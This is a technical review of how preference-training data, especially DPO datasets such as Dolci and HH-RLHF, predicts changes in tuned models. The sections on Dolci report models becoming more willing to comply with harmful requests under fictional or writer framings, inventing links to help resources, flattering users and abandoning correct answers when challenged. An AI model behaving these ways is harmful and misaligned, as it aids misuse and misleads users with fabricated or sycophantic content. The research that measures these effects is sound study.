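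HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022 to train helpful and harmless assistants, leans the opposite way. Complying with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's win rate there by 14 points. Flippant jokes also hurt a response in HH-RLHF, though they help on LMArena and Reddit.

Developers often mix datasets like these. Suppose that two equally large datasets both contain pairs of a refusal and a direct answer, and that judges prefer the refusal 35% of the time in one and 65% in the other. Refusals then win half the time in the combined data, so a regression gives them a weight of zero. A network that can tell the two datasets' prompts apart could still learn both preferences, refusing on one kind of prompt and complying on the other. It is therefore safer to list what each dataset rewards before mixing them.

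What a dataset rewards can also depend on whether humans or AI judges label it. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how much fulfilling a harmful request, instead of refusing it, changed a response's win rate. The effect was about six percentage points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges than with human annotators. The study's three AI judges all favoured concrete, measurable advice over advice that embraces uncertainty, while humans tended to prefer the opposite. Replacing human labels with AI ones can therefore change the encoded reward even if every prompt and response stays the same.

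The list also shows which pairs to fix. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which the anti-refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, and the other scores did not change significantly. So the pairs identified by the feature do affect what a reward model learns about safety. But they did not run DPO on the corrected data, and the improvement may differ in size there.

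### Preferences written as principles

Another approach is to ask a language model to explain the labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named theirs after constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by a written set of principles. They work backwards from the judgments to the principles:

1. A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes rules that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output".
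2. An algorithm groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for the first response, the second or neither.
5. The algorithm discards rules that agree with the labels no more often than they disagree, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

To test the resulting constitution, researchers give it to a model and check whether the model can predict labels it hasn't seen. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels of a standard dataset to contradict what most people and models prefer, then generated constitutions from 65 pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels about 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one. They also wrote constitutions for two LMArena users with only 9 and 12 votes. Each constitution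 improved predictions of its own user's votes but not the other's, though with so few votes they had to test on the same data they had used to write the rules.

The fourth step matters because a language model can invent a plausible reason for almost any choice. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o explain about 18,000 LMArena choices and grouped the explanations. 21 categories covered over 89% of the distinct preferences in those explanations, but that figure doesn't measure how well the categories predict choices. The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which are too broad to help a developer predict much about how a tuned model will write.

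Movva and colleagues compared their features with the principles produced by Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest items from each method per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers or for Markdown. Movva and colleagues developed one of the two methods, so the comparison is not independent. They note that some principles still added information when both sets were in the same regression, so using both can be worthwhile.

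*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) looks for the relevant properties before using any labels. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named scales, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The language model then compares options on each scale, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches each scale's scores. A preference model can then learn from a person's choices using only these directions, and the person can read and correct what it infers.

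In experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices between moral actions or between films. The named scales predicted left-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people keep or delete the model's inferences improved prediction by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but not at all for films. The film participants still clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections. People can evidently find a description of preferences convincing even when it predicts no better than the alternative, so a developer shouldn't accept a feature list just because it reads well.

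For a large general dataset, the SAE method is the best starting point. It can find specific properties that nobody thought to look for, and it gives every pair a value on every feature, which makes relabelling easy. Inverse Constitutional AI suits a few dozen pairs, or a single user or group, and its rules can be used directly in an AI judge's instructions. *From Weights to Words* works better when each person makes only a handful of choices and can correct the result. So far it is less suited to DPO data, because its scales captured 14–17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% among chatbot responses, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test those scales on people.

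### What the list leaves out

In HH-RLHF, the named features recover only 30% of the reward model's gain over chance, so the list misses most of what a network could learn from those labels. This is probably in part because the method uses only the responses, not the prompt. Whether a refusal is good depends on the request, and a single weight for refusals can't account for that. When Movva and colleagues let the response embeddings interact with the prompt, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Bhalla and colleagues instead group responses by topic and estimate each concept's effect within each group, keeping only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. They also check such lists against a trained model.

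These lists also omit correctness. Text embeddings probably don't record whether a proof is valid or a program runs, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers before they began. A list made this way would not cover a large part of a dataset like ORPO, where nearly a third of the prompts are mathematical. The lists can also miss rare properties, because Inverse Constitutional AI drops them by design and an SAE with 32 features has little room for them.

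The properties that do make the list may not be the annotators' reasons for their choices. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower than others, probably because annotators were rejecting answers that strayed from the question. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, a response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another user wanted help building a website and got advice on hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

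A network can learn the association whatever the reason for it. As with accuracy and length in the earlier example, the labels may not determine whether it learns "avoid sustainability" or "stay on topic". The two rules lead to opposite behaviour on a question about cutting a factory's emissions. Findeis and colleagues report the same problem with principles, since several constitutions can fit a dataset equally well. A forecaster can write down both rules and look for pairs where they disagree, which here are pairs where sustainability was relevant to the question.

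### Annotators who disagree

A list with one weight per feature describes an average judge, who may not resemble any real one. Suppose 80% of annotators always choose a direct answer to some prompt and the other 20% always choose a refusal. The fitted reward gap is ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of the direct answer. A person with that gap would choose the refusal one time in five, which no one in either group does. If each group's labels were fitted separately, the gap would grow without limit, in favour of the direct answer for the first group and the refusal for the second.

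If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, then at β = 1 the tuned model refuses 20% of the time, whoever is asking. At β = 0.1 the odds in favour of the direct answer are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one, and the minority's preference disappears from the model's behaviour.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that a reward fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average probability of winning against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that can represent any reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment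 with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that with enough data, DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses by Borda count, calculated against whatever responses the dataset contains.

A Borda count can fail to select a response that most people prefer to every alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a direct answer first, an answer with warnings second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the answer with warnings first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. The answer with warnings gets the highest Borda score, even though 60% of annotators prefer the direct answer to both alternatives.

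| Response | Wins against the direct answer | Wins against the answer with warnings | Wins against the refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Answer with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The direct answer beats both alternatives, but the answer with warnings gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above the direct answer's. If the three responses start out equally likely, a model trained with DPO at β = 1 gives the answer with warnings 51% of the time and the direct answer 38%. Without the pairs that include a refusal, the model would favour the direct answer three to two, so adding a response that nobody ranks first changes which answer the model favours.

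When annotators disagree, the encoded reward depends on which responses the developers sampled, even with unlimited labels. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups and three responses, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of research on machine learning and voting theory, An and Du (2026) note that preference training applies a voting rule even when its designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

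Pooled comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the poorer minority needs the information badly. The labels show only which response each person preferred, so the majority outweighs the minority and the chatbot learns to leave the information out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. The fitted ranking does match that one when disagreement is just noise that affects every response in the same way.

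Strong preferences can even cancel out. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of annotators judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. In their example, a medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time. Someone reading the pooled labels would conclude that length hardly matters, although two-thirds of the annotators care strongly about it.

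HH-RLHF has hidden context because annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on both. They then tested each model on pairs containing a safe response and a harmful one elicited by a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safety training. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%.

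Developers can detect some of this before tuning. If the dataset records who labelled each pair, they can estimate a feature's weight separately for each annotator. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment and estimated that 18% of annotators prefer prose paragraphs, although bulleted lists are much more popular overall. If the dataset lacks such records, developers can use a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who train a reward model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. They then calculate the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses. This share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A low share suggests that the labels mix different standards, but it doesn't identify them.

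## Turning the list into a forecast of behaviour

We can turn a list of what the labels reward into a forecast by assuming that if the chosen responses have more of some property than the rejected ones, the tuned model's responses will have more of it than the starting model's did. There is some reason to expect this, because DPO pushes the two responses in a pair in opposite directions. The pushes on anything they have in common largely cancel, so the model learns mainly from the differences.

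The chosen responses alone are therefore a poor guide to how DPO will change a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open language models, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate the chosen responses from a preference dataset lowered its average to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. Running DPO on the original model instead, with each of those responses paired with a much weaker one from a smaller model, raised the average to 72.9.

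### Dolci

The main test of such forecasts so far used Dolci Instruct DPO, the dataset of 259,922 preference pairs behind Olmo 3's general-purpose chat models. Many of the pairs follow the large-model, small-model recipe that Lambert describes. For others, GPT-4.1 compared responses from several models. The Olmo 3 team's first attempt at these judged pairs brought no improvement over an older dataset, probably because nearly all the responses were good. The team then included weak models in every comparison and used the worst response as the rejected one. They also added 10,000 pairs that continue longer conversations. To keep the tuned model from becoming long-winded, they limited the length difference between responses in chat pairs to 100 tokens.

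About 16% of the prompts are about coding, 10% are about mathematics, and another 10% come from safety datasets. These shares don't predict what the model will get better at. When the team added more coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks fell. They eventually designed nine mixtures by hand and chose among them by experiment.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how training on a dataset of this size will affect refusals, and separates the pairs whose prompts ask for fiction from the rest.

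| Prompts | Chosen responses that refuse | Rejected responses that refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 10% | 40% | −30 points |
| All others | 12% | 10% | +2 points |

The two rows differ by −30 − 2 = −32 points, which predicts fewer refusals on fiction prompts. If 400 of 247,000 pairs are about fiction, the difference over the whole dataset is almost +2 points, so a forecaster whose list had a single entry for refusals would expect slightly more refusals instead.

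Subtracting the second row corrects for ways in which chosen responses may differ from rejected ones throughout the dataset. If chosen responses are longer, for example, they will contain more of nearly everything. But the subtraction also removes real effects. If refusals were 30 points rarer among the chosen responses for every kind of prompt, the contrast would be zero, yet the tuned model would probably refuse less often on all of them. A forecaster should therefore look at the difference inside the group as well as the contrast.

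Two further numbers help to judge a contrast. Score each pair +1 if only the chosen response refuses, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Then

effect size d = contrast / standard deviation of the pair scores,

z = contrast / standard error of the contrast.

If the two responses in a pair refuse independently of each other, the 400 fiction pairs give a d of about −0.72 and a z of about −11. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever its sign. A contrast can have a high z but a small d. For example, a contrast of 3 points in a group of 2,000 pairs has a z of about 3, so it is probably real, but its d is only 0.07.

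The last check is to split the data in half and calculate the contrast in each half. A pattern passes if both contrasts have the same sign, as with −36 and −28 points. If they were −10 and +4, the forecaster would treat the pattern as noise.

Converting these numbers into a refusal rate requires the reweighting formula. If refusals are independent within each pair, only the chosen response refuses in 6% of the fiction pairs, and only the rejected one does in 36%. When exactly one response refuses, the complying one is therefore preferred six times out of seven, and if nothing else affected the labels, the reward gap would be ln 6, about 1.79. A model that refused 30% of fiction requests before tuning would refuse about 7% of them afterwards at β = 1, and about 1% at β = 0.5. The contrast, which is −32 points in both cases, can suggest the direction of a change and which changes will be largest,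 but the new rate also depends on β and the starting model.

### Searching for contrasts automatically

The example started from a hunch about fiction and refusals, but Bhalla and colleagues automated the search for such combinations. Movva and colleagues had built their features from text embeddings. This method instead uses activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text) from the model that is about to undergo DPO. Goodfire argues that this works better than asking another language model to read the dataset, because that model would have to guess which concepts the model being tuned will pick up.

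They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the activations. An SAE this large often splits one concept into many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. One of their two procedures starts from a group of response features and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it:

1. For each pair, add up how often each of 814 feature groups is active in the two responses together.
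2. Use these totals to sort the pairs into 512 clusters with similar content. The median cluster has 401 pairs.
3. Within each pair, score a feature +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the chosen response's tokens but not of the rejected response's, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over the feature group.
4. Subtract the average for pairs outside a cluster from the average for pairs inside it.
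5. Discard contrasts whose sign differs between two halves of the data, along with those from very small clusters or feature groups. Rank the rest by the smaller of the two half-data contrasts.

The second step uses totals because sorting the pairs by the difference between their responses would already group them by the preferences we are trying to find. Two pairs with graphic content belong together even if the chosen response refuses in one and the rejected response refuses in the other. It is then informative if most refusals in that cluster are on the rejected side.

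The other procedure starts from a kind of prompt. It groups features that tend to occur in the same prompts and, separately, features that tend to shift together between rejected and chosen responses. For each prompt group, it selects the pairs whose prompts express the group most strongly and compares the average shift in those pairs with that in the rest. The results can suggest, for example, whether the tuned model will get better at declining dangerous requests or start refusing to give ordinary advice.

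A language model names each cluster after reading examples from it, and the names don't affect the statistics. A forecaster should check the names against the pairs, as with Movva and colleagues' feature descriptions, and can do so in the public viewer that Goodfire built for Dolci. According to the viewer's help text, the z scores are too high in absolute terms, because the pairs are not independent, and are useful only for ranking.

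### How well the forecasts matched

To test both procedures, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and then ran DPO on the preference pairs. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO, measured the SAE features in both sets, and compared the changes with the differences they had found in the data.

The feature-first forecast predicted the change for each group of response features with an R² of 0.9, which means that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The prompt-first forecast predicted the change for each combination of a kind of prompt and a group of response features, with an R² of 0.58. The typical error was about a third as large as the typical variation between changes in the feature-first test (√(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32) and about two-thirds as large in the prompt-first test.

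The prompt-first forecast is harder to get right because many of its prompt clusters each contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that so few pairs often don't change the model's behaviour noticeably. With 260 fiction pairs, sampling error would also give the contrast in the refusal example a margin of about 7 points either way, which matters little for a contrast of −32 but is larger than a contrast of −5. The network may also fail to treat a rare kind of prompt as separate, in which case thousands of pairs on neighbouring subjects could outweigh the 260.

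### What the method found in Dolci

The most serious safety finding was that many pairs had a chosen response that complied with an unsafe request, from which the feature-first procedure predicted that DPO would weaken refusals. In one example from Goodfire, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a drug dealer there. The chosen response plays along, while the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model was more willing to go along with such framings. It tried to help a supposed thriller writer describe an illegal gun modification, which the SFT model had refused to do.

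Bhalla and colleagues then used standard benchmarks to measure refusals in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci and the largest on the similar Tülu 3 data. After DPO, all four complied with harmful requests more often. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, which is an improvement. DPO therefore seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general.

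The Olmo team's own results are more mixed. In *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter model's overall safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 89.5 to 89.9. Bhalla and colleagues reproduced the DPO stage themselves and used different tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Also, if a safety score counts unnecessary refusals as errors, a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can keep roughly the same score while becoming easier to misuse.

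A dataset with nearly 27,000 prompts from safety collections could still weaken refusals. One plausible reason is that when the larger model's response always counts as the better one, nobody checks whether it is safe. If the smaller model refuses a disguised request and the larger one answers it skilfully, training on that pair rewards compliance.

The prompt-first procedure found narrower problems. On sensitive subjects, such as recovery from a difficult experience at work, the chosen responses contained more links to sources of help. The tuned model added more links too, but when the researchers checked them by hand, nearly all were invented. The model had learned to write links that only looked helpful. A developer who saw only the forecast "more links on sensitive topics" might have welcomed the change.

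Another cluster contained speculative or meaningless physics questions. The model answered these neutrally before DPO, but afterwards it tended to praise the user and adopt the question's premise. Goodfire had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic in general, but the model's score on a set of sycophancy benchmarks was already high and hardly changed. A developer who relied on that score would have missed the flattery about physics. The procedure also found a cluster that few developers would think to test for, crude fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish. The chosen responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and the tuned model became more likely to write such scenes.

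### Sycophancy that the pairs did not predict

Dolci may still make models more sycophantic, despite the flat score. An appendix to Bhalla and colleagues' paper describes sycophancy as a trait that emerges from ordinary DPO. In a later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B did this 12% of the time before DPO on Dolci and 32% afterwards.

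Different starting models are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Blank and colleagues ran DPO on Dolci with Tülu 3 8B, which comes from the same base network as Bhalla and colleagues' Llama model, and the rate also more than doubled. Different tests are a more likely explanation, since giving in to an objection about a fact is a different behaviour from praising someone's physics. A forecast about sycophancy therefore needs to specify the behaviour.

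The increase also shows that the forecasting method can fail. A forecaster who compared the chosen and rejected responses would have predicted no change or a slight fall. An AI judge found that 5.9% of Dolci's chosen responses agreed with a view expressed by the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Only 11 pairs in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them.

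Blank and colleagues made a better prediction by testing the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in nearly half of Dolci, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the matching rejected ones. The researchers regenerated these responses with various pairs of models and trained 15 new models on them. The tuned model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, but only 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. The log of the ratio between the rates at which the two source models gave in predicted the tuned model's rate with an R² of 0.76. This fits Pan and colleagues' result that the encoded reward is a log-ratio between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses.

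Developers who know which models wrote the responses can therefore test those models to get a useful second forecast. This needs no analysis of the pairs, but it covers only the behaviours they think to test. The evidence so far comes from one kind of sycophancy, in tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Evidence from other datasets

Dolci is a single dataset, so it matters whether models trained on other datasets also learn the differences between the paired responses. Huang and Goyal (2025) studied this in *DCRM*, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a common source for preference datasets. They took 200 pairs from the training data and asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each pair. The options included 11 qualities that the training was meant to improve, such as truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as humour or tone. They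 then did the same for 200 pairs made up of one response from the model before DPO and one from after, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark outside the training data.

When Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on its own responses, the common differences in the data were also the common changes in the model. The KL divergence between the distributions of differences and changes was 0.21 for relevant qualities and 0.13 for irrelevant ones, where 0 means the distributions are identical. Huang and Goyal conclude that models learn feature differences in proportion to their presence in the data. Their comparison of five datasets supports a looser version of this claim. A "desired" difference is one in a relevant quality and in the right direction, such as a chosen response that is more truthful.

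| Training data for Llama 2 7B Chat | Desired share of differences in the data | Desired share of changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own responses, labelled by a reward model | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B's responses, labelled by a reward model | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B's responses, labelled by a reward model | 37.8% | 29.2% |
| One response from each of Gemma and Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 39.9% | 28.7% |
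| The same pairs, with Gemma's response always chosen | 36.3% | 18.8% |

The last dataset has the lowest share in both columns, but it is only 1.5 points below the Mistral dataset in the first and more than 10 points below it in the second. With 200 pairs per dataset, gaps of a point or two in the first column could be chance. Either way, the small difference in the data would have been a poor predictor of the size of the difference in the model.

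In an early trial with the last kind of dataset, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. The researchers also counted individual tokens. Of the ten tokens whose frequency in the model's answers rose most, five were parts of emojis and most of the others were formatting marks for bold text and bullet points. Emojis and formatting marks were much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Consistent differences in style are probably the easiest effects of DPO to predict, since they can be found by counting words.

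Huang and Goyal's main proposal is a number for how much of the difference within a pair is useful. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

DCRM = ( σ(reward margin) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability difference + 1 ).

A separate reward model scores both responses, and the reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other. The last measure is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same reward margin but the responses in one pair differ only a quarter as much, that pair's DCRM is about four times as high.

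A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the tuned model's improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. On MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, DCRM's correlation was only 0.20. DCRM can therefore roughly forecast whether a tune will help, and the feature contrasts suggest what the tune will change. DCRM also depends on a reward model that scores responses roughly as the developers would.

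### How much the 0.9 proves

Goodfire's announcement presents the R² of 0.9 as a measure of how well the method predicts which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, but the test used prompts from Dolci, the dataset the model had just trained on. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the forecast works on the other things users will ask about. Huang and Goyal's results on AlpacaEval make it more plausible that learned differences carry over to new prompts, but they used a different method and much coarser categories.

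The forecast and the outcome also came from the same SAE. If a feature that appears to represent refusals is responding to a stock opening phrase, the predicted and measured changes will match because both track the phrase, even if refusals don't change. Shared causes can also raise the correlation. If chosen responses are more heavily formatted and DPO makes the model format more, dozens of related features will move together, and each one will count as a correct prediction. A high correlation also doesn't show how large the changes were, since R² would be the same if every change were a tenth as large as the difference in the data.

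A model can even learn the predicted feature without the ability that developers associate with it. Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics problems, with human solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's answers, and DPO increased the number of digits the model wrote. But the model tended to repeat itself and write meaningless calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. A developer who correctly forecast more digits would have been wrong to expect better arithmetic as a result.

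This makes the direct tests of behaviour in Dolci more persuasive than the R². The rise in harmful compliance appeared on outside benchmarks and in several models. The physics and fan-fiction tests used new prompts modelled on the clusters, and GPT-5.5 scored the answers. However, Bhalla and colleagues present these cases as some of the most interesting and egregious. With 512 data clusters and 814 feature groups, the feature-first procedure alone ranks more than 400,000 combinations, and a few striking successes don't show how often a highly ranked prediction comes true. A fairer test would draw predictions at random from the top of the ranking, write a behavioural test for each before training, and count how many came true. It would also compare the results with those of a simpler method, such as having a language model read a sample of preference pairs and make its own predictions.

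Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it is building the method into Silico, its product for model developers, so an independent replication would be useful. Part of that work is easier because outsiders can use the public viewer to inspect the pairs behind each prediction. The viewer is also worded more cautiously than the announcement, with its strongest signals described as the differences that DPO is "most likely to amplify".

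## Comparing the data with what the model already does

The forecasts so far compare chosen responses with rejected ones, but the effect of training also depends on what the starting model would have written for the same prompt. Suppose someone rates the safety of all three out of 10, giving the chosen response 4, the rejected one 2 and the model's own 8. The chosen response is safer than the rejected one, yet training on this pair can make the model less safe, because the data doesn't include a comparison between the chosen response and the model's own.

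Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, answers with a warning 5% of the time, and answers without one 5% of the time. Judges prefer the answer with a warning in 75% of comparisons, and no pair contains a refusal. The labels then fix the reward gap between the two answers at ln 3, but they are consistent with any reward for a refusal. The table shows two possibilities at β = 1.

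| Response | Safety | Before tuning | After, if reward rises with safety | After, if only a warning earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 8 | 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.818 |
| Answer with a warning | 4 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| Answer without a warning | 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Average safety | | 7.5 | 7.96 | 7.18 |

Both rewards fit the labels equally well, but one makes the model safer and the other less safe. At β = 0.1 the average would be 8.0 under the first and 4.0 under the second.

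Kim and colleagues show that, if responses don't influence one another, a training step makes a response more likely when it wins more of its comparisons than the implicit reward predicts. Before training, the prediction is 50% for every pair, so an answer that wins 75% of the time becomes more likely at first, even if the model usually writes something much better. Under this rule, training doesn't directly change the probability of responses outside the data, so any effect on the refusals comes from how the network generalises or from a change in the two answers' combined probability.

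### How Olmo's values changed

The July 2026 post *Where do LLM values come from* reports a real case of this kind in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, along with the data. The researchers tested it on 43,960 questions, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "luxury". For each question, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly against each value (0) to strongly for it (6). An AI judge used these samples as a scale to score Olmo's response on both values. The value with the higher score won, and the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry rule to the wins to get one overall score per value.

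They took this way of ranking values from *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well a ranking predicts choices it was not fitted to. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking therefore summarizes some models well and others only roughly. It is also relative, so a value can drop because others rose.

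Olmo's ranking of values changed most during its second round of SFT and during DPO. It barely changed during the final reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. SFT moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again. The move down fits the fall in refusals that Bhalla and colleagues measured after DPO on Dolci.

The researchers then tried to forecast such changes without training. They represented each preference pair as a vector (a list of numbers) and each value as another vector, which they calculated from the test's sample responses. The forecast for a value is

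average over all pairs of (pair vector · value vector),

where the dot product is large if the two vectors point the same way. They tried three kinds of pair vector:

- the model's activations on the chosen response minus those on the rejected one;
- the direction in which the DPO loss would push the activations (the negative gradient);
- the difference between the two responses' text embeddings, which doesn't involve the model being tuned.

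A positive result doesn't show that a value will rise, because a value's vector may include a generic component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore forecast only the order of the changes, from the largest rise to the largest fall. They compared this with the actual order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

Most of the correlations were positive. Activations worked better than text embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team (Sun, Conmy and Engels), the activation forecast for Olmo's DPO stage had a correlation of 0.741. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found activations useful. Across four base models, its best forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with the real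 changes, compared with 0.05 for forecasts from written descriptions of the values.

### One factor behind many values

Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often after DPO. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the sample responses that express the value most strongly are consistently refusals, so a model that refuses less will score lower on all of these values at once. The correlation of 0.741 over 265 values therefore represents fewer separate correct predictions than the number of values suggests.

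In the later post, the researchers examined this by giving every value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample responses that are refusals. Many of the 12 leading models had value rankings that closely followed these scores. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. The researchers then built a second version of the test with less provocative questions and no refusals among the sample responses. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so a broader tendency towards caution probably links these values.

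This gives forecasters a simple baseline to beat. Someone who correctly guessed that refusals would fall, and ranked the values by refusal score alone, would explain most of the change in the rankings. The activation forecasts sometimes did better, so they contained some further information. They also indicated whether refusals would rise or fall, which the refusal scores can't do.

A shared factor may also explain why a random 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same forecasts as the whole. For a dataset the size of Dolci, that is about 2,600 pairs. A sample that small can be used to forecast broad changes with little compute, but a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the data would contribute only two or three pairs to it, so the flattery about physics that Bhalla and colleagues found would probably go unnoticed.

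### Where the forecasts failed

The forecast failed most clearly on HH-Harmless, the part of HH-RLHF that annotators had judged on harmlessness. Olmo was expected to become safer because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but it became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that the chosen responses were still highly unsafe compared with what Olmo would have written.

Their forecasts for DPO could not have shown this, since all three kinds of pair vector leave out the model's own response. Their activation forecast for SFT includes that response by subtracting its activations from those on the training response. The post doesn't test whether the low safety of the chosen responses caused the reversal. That test would require a second DPO run in which the chosen and rejected responses are both safer but the gap between them is the same.

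The researchers also ran DPO on 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with chosen and rejected swapped. The swapped pairs, which favoured refusals, had a larger and more predictable effect on the model's values. They conclude that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo the safety it had already learned.

The first training step can't cause the difference, because all implicit rewards are then zero and swapping the labels exactly reverses the step. One possible cause is resistance built up in earlier training. Another is that equal and opposite rewards can have unequal effects when a behaviour is already rare or already common. For example, if a model refuses 10% of the time, tripling the odds of refusal raises the rate by 15 points to 25%, while dividing the odds by three lowers it by about 6 points to 3.6%.

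The average direction of a dataset was still informative. When the researchers ran DPO on only the less safe half of HH-Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the model became even less safe than when they used all of HH-Helpful. But when they kept only the half of a dataset that opposed its overall effect, the changes were smaller and harder to predict. They also did not predict how large any change would be. They call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggest that their approximations may have been too simple.

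### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

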